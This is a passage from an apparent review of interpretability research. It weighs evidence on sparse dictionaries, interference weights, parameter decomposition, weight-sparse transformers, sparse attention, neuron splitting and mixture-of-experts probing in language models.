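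With these changes, steering Gemma 2 9B with latents came close to the scores Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison somewhat unfair, since developers train models to follow prompts, and they describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. When they didn't filter latents by their effect on the output, the results were only modestly worse, so matching latents to text was enough to find many that could also change behaviour.

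The comparison with LoRA is not quite like for like, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested popular topics with simple labels, and prompting also scored higher on these than on the original benchmark's concepts. They also selected a small number of latents from about 131,000. Their results are good evidence that some latents cause the behaviour their labels suggest, which puts those latents at or near the "causally used" level on Shi and colleagues' scale. But the results do not show that the rest of the dictionary is equally meaningful. Applying the same selection to a frozen dictionary would help show how much of the success depends on learned directions.

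### What a failed dictionary is evidence against

Whether a dictionary succeeds or fails is weak evidence of whether the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Critics sometimes treat the weaknesses of dictionaries as evidence against superposition, but dictionaries can fail even when superposition is present. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which guarantees superposition, and three dictionary designs still missed almost every feature. A dictionary can also give a sparse description when there is no superposition. In the example with formality and anger, a dictionary of 1,000 latents would describe the activations more sparsely than the two true features do.

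To show that a particular dictionary is wrong, researchers have to compare it with something better. Makelov and colleagues had a supervised dictionary that gave more control, and in the poodle example we know which latent should have fired. These results are evidence against individual latents and graphs, and they can be serious for a researcher who relies on one latent to detect a dangerous behaviour. But other latents in the same dictionary may still be accurate. For example, Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with the Texas and California latents does not depend on every latent being correct.

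When a frozen dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, the result is mainly evidence against using the score as a test, because the score doesn't establish whether the trained dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their controls on transcoders. An obvious next experiment would be to freeze a transcoder's decoder at random directions and repeat the interventions that Ameisen and colleagues used to test their graphs. If graphs from the frozen transcoder predicted the measured effects about as well as graphs from the trained one, accurate predictions would no longer be evidence that the trained latents are the network's own.

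## Can the trained weights be split into sparsely used parts?

Even a complete and correct dictionary of features would not explain how a network calculates one feature from another. The weights perform that calculation, but features that share dimensions must also share weights. The measured connection between two features is therefore a mixture of the connection needed for the calculation and the side effects of other connections.

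### Interference weights

To get the virtual weight between two features, one multiplies the first feature's direction by the weight matrix and takes the dot product of the result with the second feature's direction. Suppose French text should make accented letters more likely, with a weight of 0.3, and computer code should make closing brackets more likely, with a weight of 1. The layer represents French as (1, 0) and code as (0.5, 0.87), which have a dot product of 0.5, while the directions for the two outputs are at right angles. A weight matrix with the rows (0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), one for each output, makes both connections, but it also connects French to closing brackets with a weight of 0.5 and code to accented letters with a weight of 0.15.

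| Feature in the text | Weight to accented letters | Weight to closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.3 (intended) | 0.5 (spurious) |
| Code | 0.15 (spurious) | 1 (intended) |

The larger sparse network of the strong hypothesis would have only the two intended connections. In the real matrix, the spurious weight from French to brackets is larger than the intended weight from French to accented letters, so discarding small weights can't remove the spurious one without also removing the intended one. The spurious weight may still be harmless, because if the next step subtracts 0.5 from the bracket signal and applies a ReLU, French text alone has no effect on brackets.

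In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such spurious connections, which they call interference weights. They first reused the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and treated it as 100 small circuits that each copy one feature. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, with the intended ones on the diagonal. When they trained two models from different random starting points, the intended weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two.

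In a harder version, 128 features passed through 16 dimensions, and a random sparse matrix specified which inputs should affect which outputs. The sizes of the intended and interference weights now overlapped strongly. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced this overlap, so their result shows that it can happen but not how common it is. They ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence, as they would preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

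It is impractical to test each virtual weight by deleting it and checking whether the network's loss rises, because ten million latents have up to 100 trillion virtual weights between them.

### Interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder and multiplied out the weight matrices, which gave 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. They then measured how removing individual weights changed the loss.

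In one clear case, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has on the output makes the prediction worse. The weight connects two tokens, so this finding does not depend on whether a dictionary found the right features.

Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size. Ranking the weights by their estimated effect on the output probabilities worked better than ranking them by size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, or 17 times the original number of parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit of the helpful weights would require keeping at least 2.4% of the virtual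 weights, or about 8 million.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the strong hypothesis, in which deleting the interference would leave a sparse network. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units, and that the model might be sparse if described in different ones. A shorter description exists, since the original 2.9 million parameters determine all the virtual weights apart from the transcoder's errors, but people may not be able to understand it.

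### Splitting a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition splits the weights directly, without needing a list of features. In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues looked for components that add up to the network's weights. Each component should be simple, meaning it involves few matrices and has low rank, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input.

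The matrix in the French and code example shows why sparse use matters. We can write it as a sum of two simple parts in many ways, such as one part for each intended connection or one for each column. Suppose the next step subtracts 0.15 from the accent signal and 0.5 from the bracket signal, then applies a ReLU to each.

| Split | Rows of the first part | Rows of the second part | Parts needed for French | Parts needed for code |
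|---|---|---|---|---|
| By connection | (0.3, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 1 |
| By column | (0.3, 0), (0.5, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0.87) | 1 | 2 |

On a code text, the column split needs both parts because the first supplies 0.25 of the bracket signal and the second supplies 0.75. The split by connection needs only one part on either text, so a preference for few parts selects it. This split also deals with the interference, because the spurious weight from French to brackets becomes a side effect of the part for code. That part counts as unused on French texts, since removing it there leaves the output unchanged.

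This solution works only if the network itself removes the interference. If the next step subtracted only 0.3 from the bracket signal, French text would raise the bracket output by 0.2, and the part for code would count as used. Parameter decomposition is meant to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes, so it can leave out interference only when that interference does not reach the output.

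### Rank-one parts and random masks

A component in the attribution-based method can take as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method hard to use on large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, uses smaller parts. It approximates each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Part c reads the activations along v_c and writes the result along u_c, so it has rank one. A matrix may have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

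A second network predicts the importance g of each part on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, the method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, called a mask, and penalises any resulting change in the original network's output. A part with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Another penalty keeps g low, so that the method marks few parts as necessary.

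Random masks discourage the method from producing parts that the network doesn't have. Suppose it replaced a connection of strength 1 with ten copies, each at full strength and meant for a different kind of text. If it removed every copy marked as unused, the remaining one would give the right output. With random masks, the nine unused copies stay on at about half strength, so the output is about 5.5 instead of 1. A correction of −9 would make the copies sum to the original weight, but the method masks that correction too, so the output would vary widely between random draws.

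*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that parameter decomposition can identify known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms that operate on features in superposition, need several dimensions or do not line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers. Other researchers used the stochastic version to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a transformer trained on an artificial task. However, Bhagat and colleagues found that the calculations in one early test case, the network that seemed to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, probably do not overlap. This makes it a poor test of whether the methods can separate overlapping calculations.

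### Searching for harmful ablations

Random masks can miss combinations of ablations that do a lot of damage. Suppose a network has 100 supposedly unused parts, of which 50 each raise an output by 0.1 and 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the output unchanged, and random masks typically change it by only about 0.3. But removing only the 50 parts that raise the output lowers it by 5.

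Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed adversarial parameter decomposition, which also searches for the masks that change the output most. The search can weaken only parts that the method has marked as at least partly unimportant. If two parts cancel each other, removing just one would change the output, so the method has to mark both as important.

The method also penalizes parts that the network uses often, because one rank-one part can combine several unrelated connections. For example, eight connections that start from the same neuron can form a single rank-one part even if the network never uses two of them together. The ordinary penalty on importance is the same whether or not the connections share a part. If the network uses a part n times in a batch of text, the new penalty adds log₂(1 + n) for each use. If the network uses each of the eight connections once, the new penalty is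 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, for one combined part and 8 × log₂ 2 = 8 for eight separate parts.

### Results for a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 rank-one parts for its 24 weight matrices, not counting the embeddings that translate between tokens and activations. About 10,000 parts had an average importance above one millionth, and the model used an average of 205 parts at each position in the text.

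The method found sparsely used parts in this model, but no sign that they form a much larger network. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so together they could hold 18,432 rank-one parts without any overlap within a matrix, nearly twice the number in use. The model's 12,288 neurons also outnumber the parts in use. Some individual matrices may still have more than 768 parts, and the method could have missed rare connections or merged several into one.

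Together, the parts nearly matched the original model's loss (2.72 compared with 2.71). Keeping only the parts marked as important at each position raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The selected parts therefore leave out a noticeable share of what the model learned.

The method lost less performance at a given level of sparsity than transcoders trained in the usual way. Part of this advantage came from the training objective, since Bushnaq and colleagues trained their parts to preserve the model's output but trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they matched the objectives, the method no longer did better in every comparison, though it did better than the transcoders on objectives it had not been trained on.

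Unlike transcoders, the method can also split attention layers. The strength with which one token attends to an earlier one is a sum of terms of the form

(query reading) × (match between the two parts) × (key reading)

where the query part reads the current token and the key part reads the earlier one. The match is a fixed number for each attention head and each distance between the tokens.

In one such pair, the query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and the key part responds to "it". Their term is large only when both words are present, so together they detect phrases such as "it is". The query part also responds to "is" after "he" or "she", but the method usually marks it as unimportant there because no key matches. Researchers need such distinctions to separate computation from interference, since a part can respond strongly without affecting the output. The rule is cruder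 than English grammar, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These parts can span several attention heads. Another query part is active on 97% of tokens and makes several heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attends to them. Removing any other query part in that layer had no distinguishable effect on this behavior.

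The researchers also edited the model through a part that matters mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed the part's writing direction so that it promoted the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples caused fewer side effects, so the edit is better evidence of what the part does than of how useful the technique is.

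### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated new importance values for this one prediction, removed the unimportant parts, and built attribution graphs from the rest. When they did the removal without any adversarial search, only six parts remained, in two pathways.

The first pathway starts at "princess". Two parts in the first layer detect a property related to being female, and two attention parts in the last layer carry it to the position of "lost". When the researchers removed the last of these parts from the full model, its top prediction changed to "his". The second pathway starts at "lost" and uses two parts in the third layer to promote pronouns that often follow a verb.

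This account is easy to state as a rule, and it also works for a similar sentence. With only the same six parts active, the model also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But one part in the first pathway is also active in unrelated contexts, particularly scientific ones, so it has no single clear meaning.

The six parts also assign "her" a higher probability (0.895) than the full model does, a sign that the graph leaves out computations that favor other words. When the researchers searched for harmful masks on the parts outside the graph, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

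They then rebuilt the graph with adversarial masks, and it grew to 150 parts. The table shows the probability of "her" with each graph.

| | Only the graph's parts | Adversarial masks on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph with 6 parts | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Graph with 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The larger graph is still incomplete, and the search that reduced its probability to 0.443 took only four steps. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 parts. They also built a 160-part graph for "The prince lost", which shares 95 parts with the "princess" graph at the same positions.

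The smaller graph shows that six parts are enough to produce the answer, but the larger one shows that far more are needed to keep the answer stable when the rest of the network varies. The prediction might still follow a simple rule if most of the other 144 parts only suppress alternatives or correct errors. The experiment does not establish what those parts do, so the six-part explanation still describes only one route through the network.

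### Do the parts belong to the network?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether their method splits parts as dictionaries split latents. They ran it with half to four times as many parts as in the main decomposition, or about 19,000 to 156,000. In each run, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens. (The main decomposition's count of about 10,000 uses a different threshold.) By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

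This is good evidence that the method does not keep splitting parts just because it has room for more. The number of parts stayed constant with little change in reconstruction or sparsity. But that number also depends on the penalties on importance and frequency, so changing their strength could change it even if the network stayed the same.

The parts can also vary even when their number is stable. If a mechanism always uses two perpendicular directions together, rotating the pair, as in the earlier example with French texts and dogs, changes neither the parts' sum nor the number needed. One then can't tell from the count or the preference for few parts which pair is correct. Grouping parts that work together can solve this problem, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used their grouping method because they could usually interpret the parts individually.

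The adversarial results raise a more serious doubt. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far harmful masks moved the model's predictions from the original ones. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Steps in the search for harmful masks | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
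| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model was far worse than uniform guessing. Removing all the weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67, according to Bushnaq and colleagues. The search could weaken only parts that the method had marked as at least partly unimportant, and it had to apply the same choices to all 128 texts in a batch, so these parts clearly have large effects in some combinations.

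Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable. More than 9,000 parts are unused at a typical position, and an attacker can choose how to weaken each one. Even tiny effects from each part could add up to a large error that would never occur in normal use. But without an independent standard for how much robustness to expect, these results could mean either that the test is too strict or that the method has marked necessary parts as unused.

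The assumption that weights add up may also be wrong. Olah and colleagues give an example in which a larger network doubles two features using two separate weights of 2. A smaller network can store both features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and double them with a single weight of 2. Adding the larger network's weights gives 4 instead of the 2 that the smaller network uses. One could treat the shared weight as a single part, but this becomes less natural when features only partly share their weights.

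Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in their results. Some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activations were strongly positive or strongly negative along the part's direction. We would expect this if two features shared a part by pointing in opposite directions, but merging unrelated connections could also cause it.

Even finding the correct parts might not be enough to understand the whole network. Researchers calculate the connection between a part in one layer and a part in a later layer by multiplying the first part's writing direction by the second part's reading direction. The product is called a virtual weight. These directions also share the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights to contain similar interference. The attribution graphs avoid much of this problem by considering one prompt at a time, but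 they describe only the connections on that prompt.

A stronger test would use a network with a known solution, such as the one Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with fourth-power loss. They plan to test the attribution-based and stochastic methods on it. The network has 100 inputs but only 50 neurons, so its first weight matrix has a rank of at most 50. A successful decomposition of that matrix should still find 100 parts, one for each input's codeword. A method that instead found one part for each neuron would have recovered the architecture but missed the overlapping calculations.

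## Do networks trained with sparse weights reveal what dense ones compute?

Parameter decomposition has to find sparsely used parts in weights that training has already mixed together. Researchers can skip this step by training a network with so few connections that people can follow them one at a time. But any circuits they find belong to the sparse network, and a dense network may do the same task differently.

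### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained their Python models much like dense ones, except that after every step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They still calculated updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if an update made it large enough. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training. The models also included a dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

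The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels and the points where layers read from or write to a single channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore accounts for three nodes and two edges.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data, at every position in the text. They usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, the same loss as giving the right token a probability of 86% every time.

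### How one circuit closes a string

In the string-closing task, the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token. Its embedding puts a signal on one of two channels, depending on whether the mark is single or double. Neurons 863 and 2790, in the first neuron layer, take these channels as input. One detects single marks and the other detects double marks.

Together they produce the two signals, one for the presence of a mark (channel 985) and one for its type (channel 460). In simplified numbers, if each neuron outputs 1 on its own mark and 0 on the other, channel 985 carries the sum of the two outputs and channel 460 carries the difference. A double mark gives (1, 1) and a single mark gives (1, −1).

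Much later in the network, attention head 82 uses channel 985 as its key to find the opening mark, then copies the value of channel 460 to channel 83 at the end of the string. If the copied value is positive, the network produces a double closing mark, and if it is negative, a single one. The head's query hardly depends on the text. When Gao and colleagues held the query constant across all the training data, the loss rose only about a sixth as much as when they set the query to zero.

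This circuit meets the first two tests of rule-like computation, since its rule is short and it has few parts. Rounding should also work, because the signal that matters has only two meaningful values. The evidence from new inputs is good but incomplete. Across the training data, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But the researchers picked this channel as a clear example, and some other nodes in the circuit also respond to unrelated text. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that its two neurons and two attention channels have, so it doesn't explain everything they do.

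Circuits for harder tasks are less tidy. To track whether a variable holds a set or a string, the model first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. A later attention head uses the name to find that place and copies the type. The parts that do this have 100 edges. For counting nested brackets, the six main channels have 283 edges, and another 59 parts, which the researchers did not describe, add 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace these two circuits without already knowing the task. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

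### Smaller circuits at a higher cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured size. They counted edges but pruned only nodes. If 20 nodes feed into 20 others, a dense model has 400 edges between them, even if few of them matter. A sparse model with 1% of its weights nonzero would have about four if the connections were random. Pruning individual edges would make the comparison fairer, and the researchers list it as a possible improvement.

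Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. A wider model can express more with the same number of nonzero weights because they can be arranged in more ways. Specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if the model has 10 million weights in total, and about 11.4 million bits if it has 1 billion.

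The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up these blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that better software would reduce the gap but could never close it. According to the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, it remains a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also lists training instability and scalability as the method's main limitations.

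### Circuits that the full model may not use

Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that does the task, even if the full model does it another way. One researcher investigated this by repeating the method on transformers trained on simple stories, using three tasks. In the first, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In the second, it had to choose the pronoun for the first person named in prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". In the third, it had to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

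On the first two tasks, sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense model when size was counted in nodes instead of edges. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The original result therefore doesn't depend entirely on counting edges.

The researcher then made up a nonsense version of the first task, with "is" as the right answer after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule from stories, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real rule. Even 1,000 nodes can form about 10⁵⁷ different sets of 30, so a search can find one whose side effects happen to give the required answers.

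Circuits for the real tasks were also inaccurate descriptions of the model. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. The pruned version of this head had no queries or keys, so it attended equally to every token. The pruned head still worked because its remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. In the third task, one node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

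In the second task, every prompt used for pruning named one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore be right by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

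Normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales the residual stream, may cause some of these problems. Pruning shrinks the values in the stream, so the final rescaling magnifies the remaining nodes' contributions. When the researcher kept the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. On the second task, they generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so this change does not solve the problem.

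These experiments set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would be more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. The results therefore don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong. Gao and colleagues also had better evidence for the circuits they studied by hand. For example, they predicted from the bracket circuit that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list as though it were nested, and it did. But they examined only three tasks this closely, while the 16-fold figure is an average over the whole set of tasks.

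The nonsense task weakens an argument for average ablation. Gao and colleagues thought average ablation was unlikely to make models look more interpretable than they are, because the unusual activations it produces should harm performance more often than they help. That may be true of ablations chosen at random, but pruning selects the ones that help performance.

The critique also cited earlier findings that similar masks can make a network with random weights do well on vision tasks. One respondent asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large untrained networks contain small ones that can learn a task well by themselves. Those small networks still need training, unlike the ones in the cited findings. Another reply suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, as newer forms of parameter decomposition do,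 so that the search could not rely on one convenient combination of switched-off nodes.

### Explaining single weights

A weight that has a clear role in one task may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when a weight matters across all the kinds of text a model learned from. They set one weight to zero and found the positions where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model write up to 100 short rules for recognising those positions and kept the best one. For one weight, the affected tokens clustered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

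To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply gives 2.009, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, left at most 25% outside, and applied to at most half of all positions.

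The table shows the share of nonzero weights for which a rule passed testing on new text. The researchers sampled weights only from the layers of neurons, so the results do not cover attention.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
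| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones in its abstract, which match the less strict column. The stricter figures are more informative because a rule can pass on a single sample by luck.

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ only in sparsity. On the stricter test, the share of weights that were interpretable was about six times as large in the sparse model. But dense models spread their computation over many more weights, so removing one usually changes the loss very little, and the measured change is mostly noise. A dense model could therefore score low because single weights are the wrong units to examine, even if its computation has a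 simple description.

Even in the best sparse model, only 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule, rising to roughly a quarter among weights with a large effect on the loss. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

### From a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse weights rule out some solutions available to a dense network. In the network that Newgas trained to compute ANDs, every neuron receives every input and contributes to every output. A weight-sparse network could not use this circuit, so it would have to learn a different one for the same task. Adler and Shavit's lower bounds on parameter count allow a wide sparse network to store as much as a narrower dense one, but they do not imply that the two would compute the same way.

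Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. The two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens badly, with a correlation about as strong as between dense models with different random starting points. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict, whatever its circuits look like. Dense models also make the mistake on long lists that we would expect from the bracket circuit. This evidence is more specific, but the mistake may come from the architecture. Attention always takes a weighted average, so any transformer that counts brackets by averaging over the text could make it.

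The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and linked the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its latents are activations that the sparse model has to calculate with.

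Training rewarded accurate translation in both directions. It also penalised any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, in which one model handles the layers up to a certain point and the other handles the rest. The sparse model therefore has to match the dense one at every layer as well as at the output, which makes it a better guide to the dense model than one trained separately. But each hybrid switches models only once. A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four layers of neurons, so there are 256 ways to combine sparse and dense layers, and training covered few of them. Even if two layers produce the same output from the same input, they may calculate it differently.

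Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by editing a four-layer dense model in two ways:

- For a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quotation-mark channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted one. They then used the bridge to turn this change into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.
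- For a line ending in "return True", they changed a channel that indicates whether the line began with a word such as "while" or "if". The dense model became more likely to add a colon instead of starting a new line, but the effect was weaker.

The researchers call these results preliminary. They chose both nodes by hand, and the dense model is small. The edits show that the dense model has directions for these two properties and that these directions affect its output, but an ordinary dictionary could also show this. Researchers could test whether the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit by checking a prediction about its intermediate steps. In the string-closing circuit, for example, changing the type of quotation mark should change what the attention layer copies but not where it attends.

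### Making a trained model's attention sparse

Further training can also make a dense model sparser. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this for attention in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They gave every pair of tokens a gate that opens with a probability determined by the tokens' query and key. Training reduced the expected number of open gates, but put more weight on accurate predictions whenever the loss rose above a set limit.

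In GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, 0.22% of the connections between tokens remained active, or fewer than ten per attention head for a 64-token text. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained active and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The circuits also became smaller. When the sparse GPT-2 continued a repeated sequence of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for at least 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across several tasks in the two models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

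Sparse attention also helps explain why attention moves information from one token to another, which attribution graphs usually leave out. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. With so few heads, Draye and colleagues could trace what made the heads attend to "large", and found that latents related to both "opposite" and "large" contributed.

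These results suggest that much of the original model's attention was redundant. But further training changed the model's weights, so it may also have created new routes. The limit on the loss and the penalty for changing the model's predictions constrain its output, but not the steps that lead to it. In the letter task, the original model's nine highest-ranked heads were not enough to reach 90%, so the sparse model's nine-head circuit probably did not exist in complete form in the original. The method also leaves the layers of neurons dense, so it can't separate features that share neurons.

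### Splitting neurons

If features interfere because they share neurons, spreading the same number of weights over more neurons should improve accuracy. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by splitting each neuron of a partly trained network into two or four. They divided the original neuron's inputs among the new neurons so that no two shared an input. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights unchanged, and continued training.

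In the simplest example, 32 inputs form eight groups of four, and the network has to detect whether all four inputs in any group are active. With eight neurons, the dense network was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the inputs in a group stayed together, and to 88.7%, about half the gain, when the split was random.

Two groups can interfere fully when one neuron receives all eight of their inputs, as every neuron in the dense network does. Random splits help by making this rarer. If each input goes to either half of a neuron at random, a given half receives all eight with a probability of 1/256. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of such collisions falls by a factor of 128. But random splits also break up groups. A group has only a 1/8 chance of staying together when one neuron splits, and with eight neurons, there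 is about a one in three chance that it is broken up in all of them. This may be why random splits did worse than splits that kept the groups together.

On image datasets, Kong and colleagues did not know the true features, so they inferred groups of inputs from the weights. Splits based on these groups did no better than random ones, though both beat the dense network. The researchers think their method probably failed to find the true features. The gains over the dense network were largest in narrow networks and with more classes to distinguish, as expected if interference were the cause.

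These results are good evidence that sharing neurons can make a network less accurate, but they don't show that the split networks reveal the original computation. Random splits improved accuracy without following the features, so a wide, sparse network can perform better than a dense one even if its parts don't match the features. The example with eight groups and eight neurons also has no more features than neurons, and the study did not include transformers.

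### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different way, since a router sends each token to only a few of a layer's blocks of neurons, called experts. They have become the dominant choice for scaling language models, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), so it matters whether they have less superposition than dense models.

In toy models, they seem to. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes small autoencoders whose experts had neurons with clearer meanings than those in a dense network, at a comparable loss. The autoencoders also showed no phase change, unlike dense toy models. The data were artificial, and the paper leaves open whether large transformers behave the same way.

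Herbst and colleagues looked for 58 properties, such as parts of speech and kinds of computer code, in 12 language models. They used sparse probing, the method that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had applied to compound words. For each property, they found the layer (and, in mixture-of-experts models, the expert) where the classifier was most accurate. Single neurons in experts often detected a property almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several neurons. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Single neurons were less accurate in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

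Total size does not seem to explain the difference. Single neurons in OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than those in the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about 7 billion.

However, the method gives mixture-of-experts models two advantages. A layer with many experts has many more classifiers to choose from, so the best one may score higher partly by chance. The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it. This reflects how the expert works in practice, but it means the router has already done some of the sorting. For example, if an expert receives mainly mathematical text, a neuron that detects closing brackets in mathematics rarely has to distinguish them from brackets in ordinary prose.

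A neuron that detects one property well may also respond to others. The classifiers learned from samples in which half the tokens had the property, and a rarer property that also activates the neuron could easily be missing from such a sample. The results are therefore better evidence that experts have dedicated neurons for common properties than that they have little superposition. A stricter test would check what else activates each chosen neuron across all the text its expert receives, and compare that neuron with the best one from an equally large search in a dense model.
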